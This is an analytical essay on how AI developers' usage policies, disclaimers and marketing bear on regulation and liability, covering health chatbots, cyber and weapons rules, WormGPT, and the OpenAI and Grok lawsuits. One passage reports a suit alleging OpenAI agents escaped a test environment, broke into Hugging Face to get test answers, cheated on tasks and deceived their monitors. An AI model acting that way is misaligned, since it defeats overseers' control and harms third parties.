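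One product was Nu, a health coach built on a language model. Its developer, the digital healthcare company Numan, presents it as a wellness tool but planned to add explanations of users' own blood tests. The participants thought Nu would come close to being a medical device once it interpreted an individual's medical data to diagnose, manage or treat a condition, or once Numan claimed that it could. They also noted that advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is ordinarily lifestyle advice, but might be medical advice if Nu gives it to a patient taking obesity medication.

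The other product, TORTUS, records consultations and turns them into clinical notes. Its company has registered it in the lowest-risk class of medical device. It could move into a higher class if it began to suggest diagnoses as well as record them. Even without new features, clinicians may come to trust the notes and stop checking them, which would give the product more influence on care than its stated purpose assumes.

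Participants thought that a product's actual functions and risks should decide whether it is a medical device, and that a line such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" was insufficient. They wanted companies to restrict answers to approved uses, switch off diagnostic outputs in non-clinical tools and avoid names such as "Clinical Companion". They also proposed that companies publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why a product is not a device and how they prevent it from becoming one. This would be more useful to a regulator than a bare disclaimer because it would contain checkable claims about safeguards.

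Less convincingly, they regarded "You have this disease" as a sign that a product is a device, but not "You may have this disease." A developer could train a model to add "may" to every diagnosis, and a frightened patient might still act on it. The MHRA notes in its background section that, for a device used by lay people, even an indicative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis. That rule helps to set a device's risk class, not to decide whether a product is a device, but it shows why hedged wording should matter little.

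### The case for and against

One argument for treating a general chatbot as a medical device is that a company selling an app to diagnose skin conditions needs the FDA's authorisation, while a general chatbot can offer the same diagnosis without it. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, a 2025 review, describes this as a regulatory gap through which language models have entered medical use. The Airlock participants feared that strict safeguards on regulated products would drive patients to general models that have none. They recommended that unregulated models stop giving medical advice.

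The WHOOP letter supplies a legal argument for closing the gap. If people manage their hypertension with a product despite its disclaimers, a regulator can doubt that they define its purpose. A chatbot developer could reply that WHOOP's feature produced one kind of reading with an obvious medical use, whereas its own product has many non-medical uses. Under the 1980 tobacco ruling, users' behaviour alone would establish a medical purpose only if they used the chatbot almost exclusively for medicine.

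Treating the whole model as a device would also raise practical problems. Its developer might need the FDA's permission for an update that only made it better at writing code. To avoid this, the developer might make the model refuse every health question, including harmless ones from people who cannot easily see a doctor. Device regulation also relies on manufacturers to identify the risks of a defined use. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that general capabilities conflict with this approach under the EU's medical device rules, even when a company has adapted the model to one medical task.

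These objections are much weaker against regulating a single health function. The FDA already recognises that one product can combine device and non-device functions, and its discussion paper proposes evaluating the finished device, not the underlying model. Suppose a developer adds a health section to its chatbot, invites users to upload their blood tests and states that the service is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". If the section only defines the terms on the laboratory's report, the statement is believable. If it tells a user that her results point to diabetes and suggests a change of medication, it is offering diagnosis and treatment despite the statement, and the wellness policy would not cover it. The FDA could require authorisation for that section without requiring it for the rest of the chatbot.

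The same conversation in an ordinary chat window is harder to classify. A developer that has never promoted its chatbot for health or built a health feature can argue that the user alone chose the medical purpose, and the FDA has shown little interest in contesting this. That argument is much harder to make once the developer advertises such conversations as a reason to subscribe.

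## Do frontier acceptable-use policies match how the models are sold and built?

Skill at breaking into computers is harder to separate from the rest of a chatbot than a visible addition such as a health section, because a model that understands code well enough to repair it can often find ways to attack it too. Developers sell that understanding to programmers and security teams while forbidding break-ins. Whether the sales pitch undermines the ban depends partly on what the ban covers and how the developer enforces it.

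### From reviewing applications to banning uses

OpenAI's early customers needed permission in advance for the applications they built on its models. According to the change log in its usage policies, OpenAI reviewed these applications during 2021 and most of 2022. On 9 November 2022, three weeks before releasing ChatGPT, it stopped requiring customers to register their applications and began relying on automated and manual monitoring. A written list of banned uses matters more under that arrangement because the company no longer sees each project before it starts.

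Only seven of the 30 acceptable-use policies that Klyman collected in April 2024 mentioned weapons, while 26 expressly banned misinformation or disinformation and as many banned harassment or abuse. He suggests that some developers may have responded more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm.

Klyman notes that the EU AI Act requires developers to disclose their acceptable-use policies, and that companies promised the US government they would report which uses of their models were appropriate. Neither arrangement requires developers to enforce their policies. Chinese rules do require providers to act against illegal use, for example by warning or suspending users.

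### Three dangerous uses in five policies

The policies of five large developers agree more closely on biological and chemical weapons than on conventional weapons. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, now publishes its rules as SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026). Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* covers models that users can download, and a separate policy covers the models Meta hosts.

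| Developer | Attacking computer systems | Biological and chemical weapons | Conventional weapons | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans "malicious or abusive cyber activity" | Bans development, procurement and use | Bans development, procurement and use | Case by case, for approved partners |
| Anthropic | Bans finding or exploiting flaws without the owner's permission | Bans every step from design to deployment, and making agents deadlier or more transmissible | Bans developing systems "designed to deliver lethal or destructive force" | Authorised security work; some government contracts |
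| Google | Bans content that facilitates malware, phishing or disruption of services | No express clause; bans instructions for making illegal substances | No express clause; bans content that facilitates violence | Possible for science, education, art or public benefit |
| Meta (Llama 4) | Bans "malicious code, malware, computer viruses" | Bans activities covered by two US weapons laws | Bans military uses, guns and illegal weapons | Case by case, on request |
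| SpaceXSI | Bans "hacking" | Bans developing either | No express clause; bans harming people and destroying property | Official testers may bypass its own safeguards |

A bank might hire a security tester to attack its network. Anthropic permits her work because the bank has authorised it, and also permits work within an authorised bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting flaws. OpenAI forbids breaching "another's system" and does not mention consent. The words "malicious or abusive" in its policy suggest that OpenAI doesn't mean to stop her, but she would have to rely on that reading. SpaceXSI's exception doesn't cover her because it is for people who test SpaceXSI's own safeguards.

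Google's policy does not name biological or chemical weapons, but this does not amount to permission, because the policy forbids illegal activities generally, as did all 30 policies in Klyman's survey. Google also seems to treat specific examples as clarifying existing prohibitions. It explained in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it was adding explicit references to phishing and malware without introducing any new policies.

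The differences between the policies matter more for conventional weapons, which companies can make lawfully. A rifle manufacturer that used a model to help design a new rifle would break the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Llama 4 unless it had a special agreement. Under Google's or SpaceXSI's policy, it could argue that no clause covers a lawful arms business.

Klyman reports that OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, reportedly to make partnerships with armed forces easier. Its current policy bans weapons development but supports national security uses that OpenAI has reviewed and approved. The public ban therefore doesn't show what OpenAI has allowed a particular partner to do.

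### Monitoring, bans and what developers publish

A developer that hosts its model can examine what users type and close their accounts. Anthropic can also warn users or slow their service. It runs real-time filters that block some answers, and it tells users that a blocked answer does not by itself mean they have broken the rules.

Google combines automated detection with human review and notifies users when it confirms a violation. It may restrict repeat violators' Google accounts as well as their use of its AI products. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes automated scans for prohibited content and manual checks for software that connects directly to its Gemini models. Both Google and OpenAI let users appeal. SpaceXSI warns in its policy that violations may lead to suspension or termination and asks people to report them, but it doesn't explain how it looks for them.

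Meta monitors its hosted models too. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, reproduces terms from 5 August 2026 under which Meta retains customers' inputs and outputs as necessary to detect violations. A company that builds a product on these models is responsible for its own users' compliance.

Acceptable-use policies are harder to enforce when another company sits between the developer and the user. Cloud companies resell models from several developers whose policies differ considerably, and in 2024 Klyman found little evidence that they had built tools to enforce each policy. OpenAI stopped reviewing ordinary applications four years before it reintroduced prior approval, in November 2026, for services that give third parties direct access to its models. These services include some of the customers it would find hardest to supervise.

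Developers have published much more about their bans than about the results of enforcing them. Klyman describes a 2023 survey of ten leading developers in which all ten disclosed which uses they prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. Google's and Anthropic's current pages describe their enforcement methods in more detail, but a regulator would also need to know how often those methods miss a malware author or lock out an innocent programmer.

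Outside researchers could help find out, but the policies make this risky for them. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing", and SpaceXSI bans jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) unless the tester has an official role or written consent. Klyman cites an earlier finding that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption. Developers have good reasons to stop people from attacking their safeguards, but those that cite the safeguards as evidence of their intentions should expect outsiders to ask for a way to test them.

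### Selling security skills to defenders

In October 2025 OpenAI announced Aardvark, an AI agent that searches a customer's code for security flaws. When Aardvark suspected a flaw, it tried to exploit the flaw in an isolated environment, then proposed a repair for a person to review. OpenAI was advertising a skill that attackers also want, but it promoted the product as a way for software teams to protect their own code. That promotion and the isolated testing built into the agent both support OpenAI's ban on breaching other people's systems.

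A general coding assistant is a harder case, because it will examine whatever code a user gives it. In 2025 Anthropic added rules against compromising computers and networks, citing new risks from tools such as Claude Code, its programming assistant, and Computer Use, which lets the model operate a computer. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reports that the company still supported searching for vulnerabilities with appropriate consent. Anthropic tightened its rules as it gave the model more power to act, as one would expect if it intended users to follow them.

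However, the restriction depends on consent, which the model usually can't verify. An intruder can claim to be a tester and paste in a forged letter from the bank. If the developer takes no other precautions, the product's design doesn't enforce the restriction, because the product helps an intruder just as much as a real tester.

Developers have therefore started to check who is asking. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which let people doing defensive security work verify their identity so that they would be blocked less often. Anthropic adjusts safeguards for applicants who meet the criteria of its Cyber Verification Program or Life Sciences Verification Program. The bank's tester already complies with Anthropic's policy, but the company's filters may still block her until it approves her application. Even with approval, she may not attack a system without its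 owner's permission.

### One model, two products

Anthropic went further on 9 November 2026, when it released the same underlying model as two products. According to its launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Similarly, a gas supplier might sell cream chargers to anyone but large cylinders of nitrous oxide only to licensed dentists.

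Fable's design supports Anthropic's written restrictions. Anthropic evidently could have sold everyone a version with fewer safeguards, but it withheld that version from the public. Promoting Mythos may well attract attempts to defeat Fable's filters, because it tells attackers what they could obtain, but describing a restricted capability is not an invitation to bypass the restrictions.

With Mythos, much more depends on the vetting. If Anthropic investigates applicants, limits access to the staff who need it and withdraws access after misuse, selective distribution supports the ban much as a filter does. If it approved almost any company that filled in the form, it would be selling the dangerous capability with little more than a promise from the buyer. Records of refusals and withdrawn approvals, with the reasons for them, would be far better evidence of which description is right than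 the existence of an application process, which fits both.

Anthropic's rules on computer attacks exempt authorised work, but its ban on making biological agents more transmissible or more resistant to medical treatment has no such exemption. The most natural interpretation is that vetted access is for researchers whom the filters would otherwise block by mistake, such as someone designing a vaccine. On that reading, it would not cover a laboratory that wanted to make a virus spread more easily, even to prepare for a future outbreak. If Anthropic knowingly approved such a project without amending the rule or agreeing an exception, its practice would contradict its policy.

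Developers also measure the dangers that their policies describe. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats among the risks the company assesses in its frontier models. But developers also try to keep their models from refusing too much. Klyman quotes the Claude 3 model card, which describes tests of whether that earlier model wrongly refused harmless requests. A model that refused every question about malware would be useless to the people who defend against it, so reducing wrongful refusals doesn't show that Anthropic wanted to permit dangerous requests.

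### Policies for models that anyone can download

Anthropic can withdraw Mythos from a customer who misuses it, but Meta cannot withdraw Llama once someone has downloaded the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that the company cannot see what people enter into a downloaded model, or what it answers, unless they share this with Meta or publish it. Meta therefore has to learn of a violation in some other way and then try to enforce the licence.

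The licence may not help the developer much. Klyman points out that such licences depend on copyright, and that it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights. He also cites an argument that a developer cannot sue people who received the model from another user, and that the other user has no duty to enforce the restrictions against them. Llama 4's policy forbids people to remove the model's safety measures, but someone who controls the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Researchers have also weakened the safeguards of hosted models through developers' own retraining services, but the developer can shut those services down.

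Klyman found that policies for openly released models contained an average of 24.5 bans, compared with 20 for closed models. This may be because a ban burdens a developer less when the developer cannot enforce it against individual users. If so, the number of bans is weak evidence of how seriously a developer takes them. The bans can still have some effect because companies with cautious lawyers tend to comply, though most individuals never wanted to do the forbidden things.

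Meta tried to build some of its restrictions into earlier models. Its technical report on Llama 2 described training the model not to help with terrorism, theft and other criminal activities, which the licence also banned. Releasing the weights let users undo this training, but it also let them keep confidential documents on their own computers and adapt the model to their needs. The release therefore weakens Meta's written restrictions in practice, but does not by itself suggest that Meta wants people to break them.

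On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a smaller downloadable model, under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no list of forbidden uses. *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), a post by Hugging Face, which distributes the model, recommends it for coding, document analysis and personal assistants, and mentions privacy and lower costs as advantages. Willison's *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026) praised the "clean" licence as an improvement on the "janky" Llama licences.

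Fewer legal restrictions are thus part of Muse Glimmer's appeal, at least to programmers who want simple terms. That appeal does not suggest using the model for computer crime or weapons. The licence also contains no ban that the promotion could contradict, so a regulator interested in Meta's intentions would have to look at how the company trained the model and what else it said about it.

### A chatbot advertised to criminals

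In July 2023 the email security company SlashNext described WormGPT, which its seller had advertised on a hacking forum as an alternative to ChatGPT for illegal activities. He had reportedly built it on GPT-J, an older language model that anyone could download. SlashNext's researchers asked WormGPT for an email that would pressure an account manager into paying a fraudulent invoice, and it produced a persuasive one.

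The following month, after heavy press coverage, the developer told the security journalist Brian Krebs that he had started blocking some subjects, including ransomware and financial crime. He wanted people to see WormGPT as uncensored, not as a tool for criminals. He admitted that users could still get help with fraudulent business emails, although the answers would often be incomplete.

His original promotion contradicted these restrictions, and his product only partly supported them. He had advertised to hackers and promised them help with crime, and blocking a few uses later could not change what he had offered his first customers. If he had kept the new rules and stopped advertising to criminals, the restrictions would gradually have become more believable.

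The word "uncensored" would have been much weaker evidence if WormGPT's seller had not already told his customers what the model was for. A novelist may want an uncensored model because ordinary chatbots refuse to write a convincing murder, and a security researcher may want one to study malware. A seller who offers such a model to novelists leaves its purpose open.

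## Do terms of use protect developers in lawsuits over harm?

Regulators consider more than a disclaimer when deciding what a product is for, while a court in a lawsuit over harm usually decides whether the developer should pay for an injury or change how it does business. The plaintiff can often win without proving that the developer wanted anyone to misuse the product or gave the kind of encouragement that the inducement rulings require. Developers still cite their terms in these cases, mostly to argue that the user caused the harm by breaking the rules.

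### How a user's misuse affects each claim

Suppose a manufacturer sells a kitchen chair labelled "for sitting only". A buyer stands on it to change a light bulb, the seat splits, and he breaks his wrist.

The buyer could claim that the chair's design was defective. Such claims usually rest on strict liability, so he wouldn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Lanphear, a lawyer at Reed Smith who writes for lawyers defending product cases, describes two tests that courts use: whether the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. Courts generally consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use, and a manufacturer can foresee that people will stand on chairs. If a cheap brace would have kept the seat from splitting, the label may not excuse leaving it out, because some buyers will predictably ignore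 the label. The manufacturer would have a much better defence if the buyer had used the chair to prop up a car.

The buyer could also claim that the manufacturer failed to warn him of a danger it knew or should have known about. The label forbids standing on the chair but doesn't mention that the seat might split. Acceptable-use policies often have the same gap. A parent who reads a ban on using a chatbot for self-harm doesn't learn from it how the chatbot may respond to a distressed child.

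A negligence claim depends on whether the manufacturer took reasonable care, and it can apply to services as well as products. The label could hurt the manufacturer by showing that it had considered that people might stand on the chair. The label could also help the manufacturer, because in many states a court can reduce the buyer's damages if he was careless.

If the manufacturer had advertised the chair as "strong enough for anything", the buyer or a state attorney general could claim that the manufacturer had deceived customers. The buyer's misuse matters much less to this claim, which depends on whether what the manufacturer told the public was true. A disclaimer can correct a misleading advertisement only if customers are likely to notice it.

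Developers' terms also contain purely contractual provisions, such as limits on liability and agreements to arbitrate disputes. Lanphear expects these to be central to any defence, but she warns that a chatbot can undermine them. If the terms say that a service does not give medical advice and the chatbot tells a user that it does, the user's lawyers will argue that the developer has cancelled its own disclaimer. Plaintiffs have also alleged that the design of developers' sign-up pages prevented users from giving meaningful consent. In Europe, the new Product Liability Directive bars companies from excluding their liability under it by contract.

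Lanphear also reports that courts have been sceptical of misuse defences when a product's design seems to invite the reliance its terms warn against. She cites no decision for this, but it is a notable concession from a lawyer on the defence side.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

OpenAI has used the misuse defence in a case about a teenager's suicide. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, after the death of their son Adam. According to Courthouse News, they allege that ChatGPT started as a homework assistant, came to encourage Adam's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. They say it was "functioning exactly as designed" when it validated whatever he told it. Their claims include wrongful death, negligence, product liability and failure to warn.

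The parents also allege that OpenAI already had a safer design. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they say the company could detect and stop dangerous conversations, and used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material but not conversations about self-harm. Proving this would support their design claims, because OpenAI could hardly argue that such a safeguard was impossible. However, a request for song lyrics is easier to recognise than a crisis that develops over months of conversation, so the safeguard might not have worked as well for self-harm.

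In its answer, OpenAI attributed any harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted by Futurism. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI accused him of breaking its rules by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for suicide or self-harm, and bypassing its safety measures. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management (2025)).

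The claim that Adam's use was "unforeseeable" is the hardest part of this defence to believe. OpenAI had banned the use of ChatGPT for self-harm and required minors to have a parent's permission, and these rules are evidence that it foresaw both kinds of misuse. OpenAI could more easily show that his use was "unauthorized", but that would help it less. A breach of contract would have justified closing Adam's account, but it does not show that the design was safe.

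The allegation that he bypassed the safeguards is more serious. If a user deliberately defeats a safeguard that works well, the developer can argue that its design was reasonable and that the user's actions caused the harm. But if a simple pretext gets past the safeguards, a jury could treat that weakness as part of the defect. OpenAI can also dispute causation without relying on its terms. Lanphear thinks causation may be the strongest defence for developers of AI health tools, because they can point to a user's existing illness and other sources of information.

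After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for parents whose teenagers might be in distress. The announcement suggests that these features were technically possible, but not that OpenAI should have introduced them before Adam's death.

On 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped *Raine* with 11 other suits against OpenAI in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. Murphy ruled only on how the court would manage the cases, and suspended them until another judge took over. In a memorandum attached to the order, lawyers for several other plaintiffs argue that OpenAI designed the product to create dependency, citing its memory of intimate details, imitation of human empathy and tendency to agree with users.

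The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group of suits before Judge Ethan Schulman had grown to 33 by 1 December. The litigation was still pending, and no court appears to have decided whether Adam's alleged breaches of the terms of use protect OpenAI.

The defence is harder to use against someone who was not the user. One of the grouped cases concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. According to the Daily Journal (2026), the state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a separate federal case is about his. In April a judge refused to pause the federal case, without deciding who was responsible. Soelberg could not give up his mother's rights, whatever terms he had accepted. OpenAI can still argue that his actions, not its product, caused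 her death.

### A case in which warnings helped

OpenAI's warnings helped it win one defamation case. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued after ChatGPT made false statements about him to another user. OpenAI argued that the user knew the statements were false and that its terms warned of factual errors, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024). The court let the case continue at that stage, but on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial (Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*). One of her reasons was that a reasonable reader who had seen the warnings and knew what this user knew would not have taken the answer as fact.

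The warnings helped OpenAI because it had shown them to the reader, and defamation depends partly on how the reader understands a statement. Their effect did not depend on Walters agreeing to them. The same warnings would do little for OpenAI in *Raine*, because a chatbot can encourage a suicidal teenager without making any factual mistake.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability generally applies to products, not services. OpenAI therefore argues in the grouped California cases that ChatGPT is a service, which would leave the plaintiffs to prove negligence. Character Technologies tried a similar argument in *Garcia*, the suit over the death of a 14-year-old who had used its Character.AI chatbots. His mother's claims included product liability, negligence and violation of Florida's deceptive trade practices law.

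Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports that Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed in May 2025 without deciding whether the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product only where the mother's claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas the chatbot expressed. A missing age check could therefore be a defect, unlike a gloomy opinion about life. According to Futurism, she dismissed certain claims that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

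At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway did not find that the app was defective. The case settled in January 2026, before a jury could consider the design, and the settlement sets no precedent for *Raine*.

Lanphear describes two other approaches courts have taken to software. In litigation over teenagers' use of social media, a federal court in California examined individual features, such as parental controls, and asked whether each resembled a physical product. A federal court in Florida instead treated the whole dating app Grindr as a product because its maker had designed it, marketed it to the public and profited from it. The feature-by-feature approach suits a general-purpose model better because a court could decide whether ChatGPT's memory or age checks were defective without deciding whether product law covers everything the model does.

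### The states' suits over safety promises

State attorneys general have focused on what OpenAI promised. On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue the company, naming Altman as well. According to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, the state's main accusation is that OpenAI aggressively marketed ChatGPT as safe even though the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and gave instructions to children considering suicide. Florida also accuses OpenAI of encouraging emotional dependence by designing ChatGPT to act as a friend or confidant (Top Class Actions, 2026).

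In *Raine*, OpenAI relies on its rule that minors need a parent's permission. Florida alleges that OpenAI promoted the product to families while concealing the risks a parent would need to know about before giving permission. If the state proves this, the rule would look much less like a real safeguard.

Florida's claims against OpenAI include strict liability, gross negligence, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices. The state wants civil penalties and a court order that would, among other things, stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without a parent's consent (Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026)). OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment, according to WUSF's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks* (2026).

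Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but share lawyers and long passages of text (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), so their complaints are not the result of eight independent investigations. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. They allege that the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ helped create a false impression that it was suitable for children, and that users could easily get around some of its safeguards. They also allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as generally trustworthy and reliable.

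OpenAI could argue that it never promised perfect answers, because its terms warn users about errors. That argument would be convincing against a user who had read the warning and relied on a single wrong date. It would be weaker if the states showed that OpenAI's advertisements told parents they could trust the product with their children. OpenAI could also cite safeguards such as the parental controls it announced after the Raines sued. The states would have to show that those safeguards were worse than OpenAI claimed, since a safeguard can fail sometimes without making every statement about it deceptive.

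California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, concerns an attack by the company's own AI agents. In July, the agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. OpenAI's usage policies forbid customers to breach other people's systems, but the company was running these agents itself, so it has no user to blame.

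California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. He contrasts those promises with models that "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive the systems monitoring them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. This difference could be strong evidence of deception if OpenAI presented the shorter list as complete, but weaker evidence if the two figures used different definitions of an incident.

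The attack is weak evidence that OpenAI intended its models to hack other companies. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to obtain answers to a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet. California does not need to prove that intent, because its claims are for unfair business practices and public nuisance (interference with rights that a community shares). It is asking for court-ordered changes, repayment of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant.

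OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. The comparison with other laboratories may help OpenAI argue that it took reasonable care, but it does not rebut the allegation that its public statements were misleading. No court appears to have ruled on the merits of any of the ten state suits.

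### Rytr and the fake reviews

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, has considered whether selling an AI tool can be unlawful simply because customers could use it to deceive people. Rytr sold a writing assistant with a feature for generating testimonials and reviews. In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of giving customers the means to deceive consumers and of an unfair business practice. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FTC alleged that the feature's "likely only use" was to produce fake reviews. Some subscribers had generated thousands of them.

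Rytr settled without admitting liability (JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider*). The FTC approved the settlement that December, with two commissioners dissenting. The settlement banned Rytr from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

A year later, in December 2025, the FTC cancelled the settlement. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, it concluded that the original complaint had not described a violation at all. The agency identified three situations in which a company can be liable for supplying the means of deception:

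- It gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers.
- Its product is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break consumer-protection law.

The FTC found that none of them fit. The complaint did not allege that Rytr had created deceptive marketing itself, or that any customer had published a fake review. A real customer could also use the feature honestly, by asking for a first draft and then correcting the details. Large numbers of generated reviews did not show that Rytr knew or should have known what subscribers did with them.

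The unfairness claim also failed. An unfair practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The FTC found no adequate allegation of injury and no evidence that the harm outweighed the feature's benefits. It quoted Andrew Ferguson, by then its chairman, who had argued in an earlier dissent that the theory would also condemn the makers of "pencils, paper, printers, computers, smartphones".

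This is the strongest official statement that an AI product is not unlawful merely because it can be misused. But its legal weight is limited because no court reviewed it, and Rytr, which wanted the settlement cancelled, had no reason to argue the other side. The FTC was also following a White House plan's instruction to reconsider orders that burdened AI innovation, and a later commission could disagree.

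The comparison with pencils is also less convincing for Rytr than for a general chatbot. Unlike a pencil, Rytr had a separate button for testimonials and could invent details about a hotel the writer had never visited. The button was at least some evidence of the use the company intended, although honest customers could have wanted it too. The FTC would have even less evidence of intended use for a general-purpose model without such a feature.

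The order does not protect a developer that has reason to know what a particular customer is doing. Suppose a hotel owner asks a chatbot for 200 glowing reviews from invented guests, then asks the developer's support staff how to post them from different accounts. If the developer kept serving him, it could not rely on the chatbot's honest uses as a defense, even if its terms prohibited fake reviews. Ignoring his messages would not be safe either, because having reason to know can be enough.

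## Should the law look at safeguards and capabilities instead of purpose?

Proof of a developer's intent has to come from advertisements, features and internal documents, and a careful developer may leave little evidence there. Lawmakers can avoid this problem by basing a company's duties on what its product can do and what the company has done to prevent harm. For cream chargers, such a law might require every shop to check customers' ages and limit how many boxes each person can buy. An inspector could enforce it without proving that an owner who keeps balloons by the till intends customers to inhale the gas.

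The European Union adopted a version of this approach in 2026, after users of xAI's chatbot Grok made a very large number of sexual images of real people.

### The Grok image-editing affair

In late December 2025, X, the social network under the same ownership as xAI, let its users alter pictures posted on the site with Grok. Many users asked Grok to put women in bikinis or undress them, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the full set were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The group counted people in underwear and swimwear as sexualised, so many of these images were not nude. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) puts the number of nude images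 in the thousands, including some of minors.

xAI's acceptable-use policy already forbade users to depict people's likenesses in a pornographic manner or to sexualise children. Its promotion was more permissive. The company had launched an image and video generator in August 2025 with a setting called "Spicy", and during the affair its chief executive, Elon Musk, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Both suggest that xAI welcomed sexualised images. But neither was an invitation to undress a stranger, since Musk could consent to his own picture and a "spicy" video can show an invented person. Musk also warned that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

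A regulator that had to prove xAI intended the abuse would therefore face a serious counterargument. Showing that xAI's safeguards were inadequate would be much easier, because Grok had carried out the requests repeatedly and in public.

On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok's image generation on the site to paying subscribers. Paying users are easier to identify, but subscribers could still make the same pictures. Five days later X announced that it had blocked everyone from using Grok on the site to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The announcement suggests that xAI could have tried a technical block from the start, though it doesn't show how well the block worked.

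Regulators started with existing laws. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. California's attorney general opened one into xAI two days later and soon demanded that the company stop. On 26 January the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features.

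Minnesota passed a law against "nudification" technology, which adds realistic intimate parts to a picture that did not show them. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the law took effect on 1 August 2026 and carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued days before that date, arguing that the law restricts speech because of its content and is too broad. On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state (Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). xAI has appealed.

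The judge did not make a final ruling on whether the law is constitutional. In the United States, laws like Minnesota's may be more open to free-speech challenges than drug laws because they target the images a product makes rather than the product's sale.

### The EU ban on sexual deepfake systems

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to the AI Act. The first concerns systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The second concerns systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026.

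A provider can break the new rules in two ways. One is to market a system whose intended purpose is to produce the forbidden material. The other does not depend on the provider's purpose at all, and has three conditions:

- The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make the forbidden output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
- Users can obtain that output without significant technical modification.
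- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the output reliably and to correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report.

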